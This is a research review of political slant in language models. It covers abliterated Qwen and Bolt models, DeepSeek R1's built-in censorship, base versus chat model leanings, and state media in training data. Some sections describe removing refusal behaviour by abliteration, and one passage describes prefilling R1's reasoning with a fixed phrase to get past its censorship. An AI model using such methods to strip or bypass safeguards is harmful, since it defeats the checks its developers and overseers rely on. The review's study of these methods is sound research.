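Anyone who can already run the models can run the paired test. Ko ran all of his models on one home graphics card. With 22 pairs and three phrasings, each language needs 132 short prompts, and llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally, reports the probabilities. If a program doesn't report them, the user can ask each question 20 times and count the yeses. On Bolt, the two methods gave closely matching results that were never on opposite sides of 0.5.

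To compare the original and uncensored versions fairly, the user should run both with the same compression, settings and system prompt, and include a few control pairs. Small differences will still mean little. Even with 16 pairs, Bolt's score of +0.05 in Simplified Chinese had an uncertainty range of -0.22 to +0.31.

A questionnaire is quicker to set up, but the user should vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the results. To test framing, the user can ask each model for matching essays on both sides of an issue, word the request several ways, and compare the essays. A second local model can grade a large batch if the user checks a sample by hand, since the grader may also be slanted. To test for omission, the user has to know which argument or fact is missing, and may need to compare the answer with a source written by someone who disagrees with it.

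## Does a model that no longer refuses still take the same positions?

A model sometimes answers more freely when it runs outside its maker's servers. Naseh and colleagues gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B the 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 had censored. The downloadable version clearly refused only 13 of them, while the same model on Alibaba's website was much stricter. The website probably has a filter that the download lacks.

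R1's censorship, by contrast, was in the weights, so it remained when people ran the model privately. To measure its extent, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each of 96 topics sensitive in China. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

The missing information was still in the model. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored a question. When the researchers started the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the words if necessary, R1 answered 97.86% of the prompts in full. It also summarised and translated articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, without any sign of censorship. R1 had apparently learned to censor its answers to direct questions on these topics.

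DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. On the same English prompts, Naseh and colleagues found refusals or stock statements in at most 0.3% of these models' responses. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version in Chinese. Human reviewers coded 32 of its answers and found no refusals, but 78% used the Communist Party's framing and none was accurate. The results could differ because the studies used different languages or because they looked for different things. Language does affect the full-size R1, which censored its answers to 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese translation and 61% in Farsi.

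Refusals are an even worse guide to the positions of Alibaba's newer models. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Qwen. A model from April 2025 refused a quarter of them, and two from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the average score for government framing rose from 4.83 to 5, the top of the scale. The same models scored about 1, the neutral end, on matching questions about Western events, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970. The scores are approximate, because one AI judge gave all of them and two of the answers were short scripted replies that resembled refusals. But an edit that only removes refusals would have almost nothing to remove from the newer models.

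Researchers who count only refusals miss selective framing and evasive answers. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) call explicit refusals "hard censorship" and selective framing "soft censorship", and study only the refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected without refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their Chinese-language political answers and 2% of their English ones.

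### Two models before and after abliteration

The most direct evidence on altered models comes from *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, in which Ko compared NVIDIA's Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next each with an abliterated copy made by volunteers. He ran both versions of each model with the same software and settings, and gave them his 22 statement pairs in English and both Chinese scripts. He also collected 972 written answers to 27 open questions.

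Abliteration hardly changed Bolt's stance in any script. The paired score rose by 0.06 at most, and the main change was that the model said "yes" more readily. This is weak evidence that uncensoring leaves a model's opinions unchanged, because the original model had refused only once in its 243 answers to the open questions. The edit was also incomplete, since rounding during storage undid about half of it in 28 of the 100 altered blocks of weights.

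Qwen is a better test because it had more refusals to remove. When Ko asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the original refused to answer 23 of 27 times. The other four times, it gave the official account without mentioning that the army had fired on civilians. The abliterated version never refused, and its stance also changed. In the table, the original's figure comes before the arrow and the abliterated version's comes after it. A positive score favours Taiwan's side.

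| Qwen | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired score, Taiwan's status (16 pairs) | -0.07 → +0.20 | -0.36 → -0.15 | -0.15 → +0.20 |
| Paired score, 1989 (3 pairs) | +0.09 → +0.52 | -0.01 → +0.42 | +0.06 → +0.67 |
| Paired score, all 19 pairs | -0.05 → +0.25 | -0.31 → -0.06 | -0.11 → +0.27 |
| "Yes" to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" | 0.92 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.90 → 0.80 |

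Across the 19 pairs, the score rose by 0.25 to 0.38. The edited model answered "yes" to Beijing's side less often, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the rise. In Traditional Chinese, for example, the average fell from 0.59 to 0.33. The original model already put nearly all of its probability on "yes" or "no" for the yes-or-no questions, so the edit didn't simply reveal hidden answers.

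This partly supports the claim that uncensoring removes bias. The case is strongest for 1989, where the answers can be checked against the historical record. In Traditional Chinese, the original model gave "yes" a probability of 0.57 for the statement that the army fired on civilians and 0.58 for the statement that it didn't. The abliterated version clearly favoured the true statement in all three scripts.

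Even so, the edited Qwen still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in every script. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability of "yes" dropped to 0.33 in Traditional Chinese and 0.09 in English, but stayed at 0.80 in Simplified Chinese. The edited model didn't take Taiwan's position under that name either. When asked whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, it gave "yes" a probability of at most 0.12.

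### What stayed in the written answers

Qwen's written answers show the same partial change. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close equivalent, appeared in 166 of the original's 243 answers and 115 of the abliterated version's. When the question was in Traditional characters, the original replied in Simplified ones in 42 of 81 answers, and the abliterated version did so in 12.

The abliterated Qwen also kept the Chinese government's vocabulary for the events of 1989. Its first sentence on the subject in Traditional Chinese said that people usually call them the June Fourth incident or "the 1989 turmoil", a short form of Beijing's term. Asked in Simplified Chinese for one name for the events, it once answered "political turmoil". Bolt also used such terms, but always attributed them to the Chinese government or its hardliners. A user who checks only whether Qwen now discusses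 Tiananmen would miss this difference, because both models answer the question.

Bolt had its own evasion that abliteration did not remove. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwanese independence, the original and edited versions gave the same reply in eight of 12 answers: "I am a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers." They never gave it in English. The reply isn't phrased as a refusal, but it doesn't answer the question.

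### Why the edit moved Qwen

Ko suggests that Alibaba may have trained Qwen's stock political lines together with its refusals. If so, both could depend partly on the same direction inside the model, and deleting that direction would weaken both. An experiment on another Qwen model gives this some support. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes steering that model away from refusal while it was running, without changing its weights. The original refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system, and the steered version gave what the paper calls a balanced answer, with no anti-Chinese slant. This is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

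The explanation doesn't hold for every Qwen model, though. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that the direction for politically sensitive questions was almost unrelated to the one for harmful requests. He removed the harmful-request direction, which is roughly what abliteration does, and asked the model about Tiananmen. Of 48 answers, 35% were still refusals, 23% were evasive, and none was accurate. Ordinary abliteration may therefore remove political censorship in one model but not in another from the same company.

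Removing the political direction itself stopped Qwen3-8B from refusing, but the model then put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen and Waterloo in place of Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. It named the wrong event in 39% of answers and was accurate in 1%. Some of the edits were strong enough to garble the text, so a gentler one might do less damage. Frank reports that the same approach worked cleanly in three other models, but the evidence is thin, because accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

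Part of the shift Ko found may come from extra numerical precision or undisclosed training rather than from abliteration itself. The volunteer who published the abliterated Qwen copied the altered weights from somebody else's version and stored 89 of the 144 altered blocks at higher precision than the original. Ko confirmed that nothing outside those 144 blocks had changed, but he did not recompute their contents. He notes that ordinary fine-tuning confined to the same blocks would have passed his check. Someone who downloads the file has no easy way to find out whether precision or training contributed to the shift.

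It is unknown how typical either model is. Ko tested two model families, each in one heavily compressed version that stores many weights in about two bits each, and compression can itself affect a model's answers. He had prepared the written answers for two people to code without knowing which model wrote them, but they had not yet done so. He is also a member of Taiwan's parliament and wrote some of the statements himself. That matters less for a before-and-after comparison, because both versions of a model got identical statements, and he has published the raw answers. The rise in Qwen's scores is much larger than chance would explain, so the main doubts are about what caused it and whether other models would show it.

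### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

If abliteration removed only refusals, it would not affect tasks that a model never refuses. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* by giving each model the same analysts' notes and debate about a company listed in Warsaw, then asking it to bet on whether the shares would rise or fall. The four models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five attempts at each decision, and never refused.

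The models were a Gemma and a Qwen, each tested in its original form and in a version abliterated by the same volunteer. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise in share prices 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered a prediction of this shift before collecting the data. Predicting weekly share prices is close to guessing, and neither the original nor the abliterated versions showed any skill at it, so the change is in the models' inclination rather than their ability.

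Abliteration raised Qwen's reported confidence in its decisions by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemma's very slightly. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked for one sentence arguing against their own decision, and in Qwen such words fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per hundred. That finding is more tentative because Fafuła settled the list of words only after the run. Another of his registered predictions, that the original models would report very low confidence more often, failed because almost no decision in any version fell below his threshold.

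Fafuła, an independent researcher, tested only one volunteer's edits and looked at bets on shares, not political opinions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that abliteration affects only refusal. It also resembles the change in Bolt, which became more likely to say "yes" to both sides. Weakening a model's tendency to decline may make it more positive in general, although neither study tested that explanation.

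He also found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. He discarded that run and repeated it with the original model's template. Home users could easily run into the same problem. If they compare two downloads without checking that both use the same template, they may mistake a formatting fault for a change in the model's positions.

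Suppressing refusal can also change a model's moral judgement, but it doesn't always. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports tests of three models on moral questions before and after suppressing the refusal direction. Accuracy changed little in OLMo and Qwen, but fell from 0.75 to 0.604 in Llama. Random edits of the same size left Llama at about 0.75, so the loss was specific to that direction. At half-strength suppression, Llama still refused 90% of the time, but its moral judgement had already worsened. The test had only 48 items, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

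Accuracy on popular misconceptions also tends to fall slightly. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions whose popular answer is false, and the LessWrong post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* lists drops of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points across four carefully abliterated models. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a larger drop of 7.1 points. These drops matter to users who want a more truthful model, though the benchmarks don't measure political slant.

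### Softer wording

The criminal-law study also provides evidence for abliteration. Models sometimes soften the facts of a crime when they summarise court documents. The researchers' checks flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% after abliteration. A separate translation test showed almost no loss of quality. So abliteration can improve framing as well as stop refusals, at least where a model softens its language for the same reason that it refuses.

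A model's word choices may be harder to change. An April 2026 Morgin.ai blog post compared the probabilities that seven pretrained models from five labs gave to charged words. According to llmmadness's summary, *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, models with safety filtering gave these words much less probability than models trained on open data did, even when they did not refuse. The post calls this a "flinch" and reports that it persists in supposedly uncensored models.

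If that is right, an uncensored model could answer every question and still use milder words. But this finding comes from a blog, and models from different labs differ in much more than their safety filtering, so the comparison can't show that filtering caused the gap. A charged word can also have a low probability for reasons other than political slant. For example, a model trained mostly on encyclopedias and textbooks would rarely produce insults, whoever they were aimed at.

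### A larger effect than abliteration

For Bolt, whether the prompt used Simplified or Traditional Chinese characters mattered about ten times as much as abliteration. Ko gave the model the sentence "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" and measured the probability it assigned to "yes". This was 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. On the 16 pairs about Taiwan's status, the gap between the two Chinese scripts was 0.53 before abliteration and 0.51 after it. For Qwen, the gap was 0.29 before and 0.35 after, so the script mattered about as much as abliteration.

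The most likely explanation is that the script serves as a cue for whether the model is continuing text from mainland China or from Taiwan. To check whether script and political vocabulary are correlated on the web, Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection for training language models. He searched the roughly 53,000 that mentioned Taiwan for terms typical of Beijing's usage, such as "reunification of the motherland", and for terms that imply Taiwan is a state, such as the name of its legislature.

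Beijing's terms appeared in 14.5% of the Simplified documents and 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Terms that treat Taiwan as a state appeared in 4.5% of the Simplified documents and 11.4% of the Traditional ones. The difference was almost as large on general addresses such as those ending in .com, so it did not come only from Chinese and Taiwanese websites. Simplified documents outnumbered Traditional ones by two to one among documents that mentioned Taiwan, and by five to one overall.

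These counts measure vocabulary, and more than four fifths of the documents about Taiwan contained none of the terms. FineWeb-2 is also not either model's training data, so the audit shows only that the pattern exists in the kind of text models learn Chinese from. NVIDIA says its post-training data includes material written by Chinese companies' models, and that it filtered nationalistic narratives out of some of it for the larger model from which it made Bolt. Bolt's gap could have come from web pages, from those later examples, or from both.

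## Do political leanings come from pretraining or from later training?

Switching to the base model lets a user avoid a chat model's political leanings only if those leanings came from post-training. If they came from pretraining, the base model has them too, and so will anything volunteers build on it. Hartford's plan for uncensored models assumed that the leanings came mainly from post-training, since he blamed them on answers copied from ChatGPT.

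There seems to be evidence for both pretraining and later training. Studies of the training text find that models, including base models, tend to share the political leaning of their text. Studies that compare a base model with its chat version usually find the base model near the centre and the chat version to its left.

### Political text in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose families whose pretraining collections don't overlap, so that a shared source couldn't explain a shared political leaning. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 version.

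The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining collection and 200,000 from most of the other collections, leaving out code, maths and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral by American standards. Their instructions listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, for example, and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. The neutral label also covered documents unrelated to politics.

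To check the labels, the researchers used 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated. The two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often mistaking the rest for neutral. They did better on 145 documents from an Olmo pretraining collection, finding 89% of those that leaned right and 81% of those that leaned left. The counts below therefore probably understate the amount of left-leaning text.

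| Training data | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, the more selective text that follows | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
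| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every collection, political text makes up a small share and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but the imbalance is much larger.

Some of that imbalance may come from refusals. One of the most common topics among the political documents in the example answers has the keywords "harmful", "stereotypes", "respectful" and "request". Documents on this topic look like a chatbot's replies to offensive requests, and a classifier could easily label a short warning about stereotypes as left-leaning. If so, deleting the refusals, as Hartford did, would also remove some of the slant. But this is only a guess from keywords, and the topic was also common among the right-leaning documents.

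Ceron and colleagues also matched documents' web addresses to 94 American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents. But the researchers had classed 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) as left-leaning, so a collection that drew equally from every outlet would have given almost the same result.

### How closely models match the text

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policy positions, including expanded social welfare, free-market economics and restrictive migration policy. They scored each collection on each issue:

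stance of the text = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for instance, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society", which covers causes such as civil rights and gender equality, and 641 opposed it, giving a score of +0.52. Only 234 documents supported restrictive migration policy and 280 opposed it, giving a score of just -0.09.

They scored the models from -1 to +1 on the same issues, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in many different wordings.

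The two sets of scores matched closely. Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no such relationship. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining collection, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant because so many of its answers were invalid. Five of the seven pairs involve versions of Olmo 3, so the average mostly describes that family of models.

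The four pretraining collections also resembled each other, with an average correlation of 0.96. Their different sources and quality filters changed the strength of the stances on foreign and economic policy but left the overall pattern much the same. Switching from one general English web collection to another will therefore probably not change a model's politics much.

This similarity also weakens the evidence that a particular collection shaped a particular model. If every collection has nearly the same pattern, a model will match one it wasn't trained on almost as well as the one it was. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, which compared eight models with five pretraining collections on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, the researchers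 searched the collections for documents with relevant keywords and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. On a sample of 80 documents, Llama's ratings agreed fairly well with the researchers' own.

The political leanings of two post-trained versions of the first Olmo had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those in Dolma, the collection used to train it. But the leanings of Google's Gemma and of GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also correlated significantly with those in Dolma and two other public collections. These models may have learned from similar web pages, but the correlations alone can't show which pages, or whether the leanings came from them.

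Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with the opinions of Americans surveyed about the same cases. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its answers correlated at 0.48 with the opinions of Democrats and at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public collection of text similar to the one Meta used for training, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not significantly match those three collections, possibly because its training text in other languages had a different mix of political views.

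All eight models had been through post-training, so this study can't separate the effects of the two stages. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, but that may only mean that the example answers used to train chatbots rarely discuss subjects like lethal injection.

### Comparing base models with their chat versions

Faulborn and colleagues put 89 political statements to 11 models and collected 88,110 answers. The statements came from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of social attitudes. They scored each model from -1 (always took the left-wing side) to +1 (always took the right-wing side).

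The base versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral all scored close to zero overall, and their versions trained to follow instructions were all clearly further left. The most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the end of the scale, and GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre, so post-training does not have to produce a strong lean.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of shift in newer models. They asked the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B the policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and placed the models on a scale derived from the voters' answers. On the 2022 questions, people who called themselves strong Democrats averaged about -3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

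All three chat versions scored around -2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the score of strong Democrats. Qwen's chat version was 3.4 points to the left of its base version, Falcon's 2.9 points and Llama's 1.0 point. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points.

Llama moved least on the 2022 questions because its base version was already at -1.73, between the weak and strong Democrats. The other base models were within about a point of voters who identified with neither party. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the lean. On the 2022 questions, Llama looks like a case of amplifying, which matters to someone who wants to go back to the base model because that version already leaned Democratic.

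### Are base models neutral or only erratic?

A score near zero can come from balanced answers or from answers that have little to do with the question. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested models for bias in four ways. Rozado compared their vocabulary with that of congressional Democrats and Republicans, had another model judge the politics of their policy recommendations, measured how favourably they described 290 public figures, and gave them three political quizzes. The quizzes placed base models near the centre, but the other three methods found that they leaned mildly left. On his combined measure, every base model was less slanted than every chat model.

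Rozado warns that this mildness may be misleading, because base models often write incoherently, which can make measurements of bias "noisy and attenuated". Suppose a base model would score -0.4 if it always addressed the question, but three quarters of its answers ignore the question and average out to zero. Its measured score would be -0.1. Training it to answer questions properly, using examples with no political content, could then move its score to -0.4. The model would appear to have moved sharply left, although the training added no new opinion.

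Faulborn and colleagues' scoring method can't rule this out. They asked the model about each statement and its political opposite, so a model that agrees with both scores zero, as it does with Ko's paired score. Their estimates for the base models were also much less certain, because those models gave worse answers.

To check whether answers depended on the order of the options, Aldahoul and colleagues reversed "Support" and "Oppose". They dropped Mistral Nemo because its base version always chose the first option. The three base models they kept gave the same usual answer in both orders on more than 85% of the questions. However, reversing the options would not detect a tendency to answer "Support" to any proposal. A model with that tendency would land near the centre on a survey that mixes liberal and conservative proposals. The base models' near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers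 could reflect either this tendency or a real mixture of positions.

Another way to get better answers from a base model is to show it examples of questionnaire answers. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave models 60 political questions with a Swiss member of parliament's answers, then asked them to predict that politician's answer to another statement. They repeated this for up to 192 politicians and seven target statements. They measured bias on each statement as the difference between the average probability the model gave to "yes" and the share of politicians who said yes.

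For Llama 3.1 70B, the average size of the bias was almost the same before post-training (9.2 percentage points) as after it (9.4), but its direction sometimes changed. The base model overestimated by 21 points the support for the view that children do best when one parent stays at home, while the chat version underestimated it by 26.5. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias more than doubled, from 12.8 to 28.7 points.

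Even with 60 examples, the large base model gave "yes" a probability of about 55% on average and rarely moved far from that. It predicted 54.5% of the politicians' answers correctly, which is worse than the 61.6% it would have got by always guessing the more common answer. The chat version got 83.9%. The base model's small bias may therefore come partly from giving "yes" and "no" similar probabilities whatever the question, so the method of Haller and colleagues reduces the problem of erratic answers without solving it.

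### How both findings can be true

A base model can be close to neutral and still correlate almost perfectly with its training text, because correlation depends on the pattern of the scores, not their size. This table illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

| Position | Training text | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More social welfare | +0.6 | +0.15 | +0.9 |
| More environmental protection | +0.4 | +0.10 | +0.6 |
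| Freer markets | -0.4 | -0.10 | -0.6 |
| Tighter immigration limits | -0.2 | -0.05 | -0.3 |

Both models' scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the text's. The base model's scores are a quarter as large as the text's, so a questionnaire would probably place it near the centre. The chat model's scores are one and a half times as large as the text's, so the same questionnaire would place it well to the left.

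The results for Olmo 3 are similar. Its stances pointed the same way at every stage of training and differed only in strength, though the base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues. The correlation with the data was already 0.91 or 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. Pretraining may set the direction of a model's leanings and post-training their strength, which would explain the findings of both groups of studies.

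Experiments support the claim about strength. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that post-training can exaggerate any imbalance in its examples. Most of the change seems to happen early in post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that training on example answers largely settled a model's stances, and that standard preference training afterwards changed them little.

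The claim about direction is less secure. Olmo's example answers lean the same way as its web text, so either could have set the direction of the finished model. The base model is better evidence because it had not yet been trained on those answers. But eight issues are very few for a correlation, and the plausible range for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Olmo 3 is also the only one of the three families with published data for every stage. Ceron and colleagues call their results "associative rather than causal", meaning the results don't show what would happen if someone changed the text.

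Studies of models' internal workings suggest that models learn to distinguish between kinds of moral concern during pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their chat versions and found that the base models already represent these concerns separately, and that post-training altered the representations but did not create them. This doesn't mean that a base model favours any of the concerns, because a model has to distinguish left-wing from right-wing arguments to write either.

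*The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes the stronger argument that post-training in Llama 3.1 8B is shallow and leaves the model's partisan structure intact. On this view, post-training hides a leaning that was already there, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues think it adds or strengthens one. Both could happen in the same model if, for example, it learned to sound balanced when asked for its opinion but still favoured one side in a forced choice.

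### China is a counterexample

Post-training also seems to set the direction of a model's leanings on relations between countries. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how favourably seven families of models treated China before and after post-training. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the models from all three Western companies became less favourable to China, while those from three of the four Chinese companies became more favourable. The exception, 01.AI's Yi, became slightly less favourable.

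Alibaba's Qwen is the clearest case. Its base model was trained mainly on Chinese-language text, yet it scored -0.15 on a log-odds scale where zero is neutral, a result indistinguishable from chance. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. Erratic answering is a less likely explanation for the base model's score here, because the model followed the required answer format more than 99% of the time, although it could still have chosen between the permitted answers more or less at random.

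The effect of post-training may be harder to see in American politics because the companies' post-training data push models in the same direction. Qwen and Llama both ended up near the strong Democrats on American policy questions, even though Qwen's developer is Chinese and Llama's is American. When every company's post-training pushes the same way as the web text, it is hard to tell which of the two set the direction. On China, the companies push in different directions, so the effect of post-training is visible.

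This also bears on Ko's finding that an abliterated Qwen remained closer to Beijing's position than Bolt did. If Qwen's leaning on China came mostly from post-training, abliteration removed only some of what Alibaba had added. In that case, someone who wanted to avoid that leaning might have done better to start with the base model, though results from one Qwen model may not apply to another.

### What starting from a base model would avoid

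An abliterated chat model has been through all of its maker's post-training, so it can keep leanings from both pretraining and post-training. Starting from a base model should avoid the stronger leanings that post-training adds, including much of Qwen's leaning on China, but probably not the milder left-wing lean that Rozado found in base models or the pattern that the Olmo 3 base model shares with its web text.

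The user would also have to turn the base model into an assistant, which means choosing new example answers. If a chatbot wrote those answers, as with the uncensored WizardLM, training on them could reintroduce the chatbot's leanings. Choosing new preference data doesn't give the user complete control either. Developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers during post-training, and they usually build it from a base model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama systematically favoured different values from those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data.

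The label "base model" is also becoming less reliable, because chatbot text can enter a model's training before post-training begins. Ceron and colleagues found a common topic among the left-leaning documents in Dolmino 3 with the keywords "user", "assistant", "request", "sustainable" and "climate", which suggests conversations with a chatbot about the environment. In *It's the humans, not the data*, GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the only base model that was not close to neutral, and the paper suggests that it may already have learned from instruction-style data. Someone who downloads a base model trained on such text may therefore still get some of the chatbot opinions they wanted to avoid.

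## Does changing the training data change a model's values?

Ceron and colleagues found that models' leanings correlate closely with their training text. To test whether the text causes the leanings, researchers have to change the text, train a model on it and compare the results.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' scores on the Political Compass Test generally moved towards the politics of the text. The test is a weak measure of this effect because training on non-political text can also shift scores, as Kamal and colleagues found. Newer experiments compare several kinds of text, and some change the text from the start of training.

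### Training Llama on Chinese state media

China's government writes articles and directs newspapers to publish them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used these scripted articles to test whether government text can shift a model's answers. They started with the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining in three separate runs. The first run used scripted articles. The second used other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third used general Chinese web pages, excluding those that overlapped with state text.

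Each run used 64,000 training documents, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every copy, and the original Llama, on the same 6,706 mostly English examples so that the models could answer questions. They asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each new answer was more favourable to China than the original Llama's.

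If the extra text had made no difference, the new answer would have been more favourable about 50% of the time. After only 6,400 scripted documents, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time. This figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much.

The other two runs also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the comparison with unscripted newspaper articles is the best evidence that the scripts had a separate effect. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original Llama and the version trained on web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

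Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. The effect was weaker when they translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, so it depends partly on this later training.

The amount of text was small, at most about 3.3 million tokens across 6,400 documents of up to 512 tokens each. But the model saw nothing else during that stage, which came at the end of pretraining, when new text probably has more influence on the weights. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be mixed with a vast number of other pages. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

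The difference in the amount of state media in the training data may also explain an apparent conflict with *It's the humans, not the data*, which found that Qwen's base model was close to neutral on China even though Alibaba had trained it mainly on Chinese text. State media was probably only a small share of that text. The two studies also measured favourability in different ways.

### Signs of state media in commercial models

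Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on different text, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that state media had already influenced these models. They first compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection built from Common Crawl, with two sets of state-coordinated text: about 530,000 newspaper articles traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

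The researchers counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. That was 12 times as many as they found using a similar amount of text from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The 1.64% figure therefore understates how much of the political text comes from the state.

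Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The other 88% contained the wording but came from elsewhere, so a curator who blocked only the known sites would have missed them.

To check whether commercial models had trained on such text, the researchers collected 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the state media text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the text changed the models' opinions.

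If changing the training data changes a model's values, the models should be more favourable to China's government when people ask in Chinese. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language had been used. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same difference, which was larger in the bigger model from each company. In that test, GPT-4o judged the answers from OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged those from the Claude models, so each judge was partly rating its own answers. The difference also appeared with 952 questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

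The last comparison covered 37 countries other than China in which at least 70% of the national language's speakers live. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country's government in the national language and in English. Where the press was less free, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so a general tendency to be positive in those languages can't explain it.

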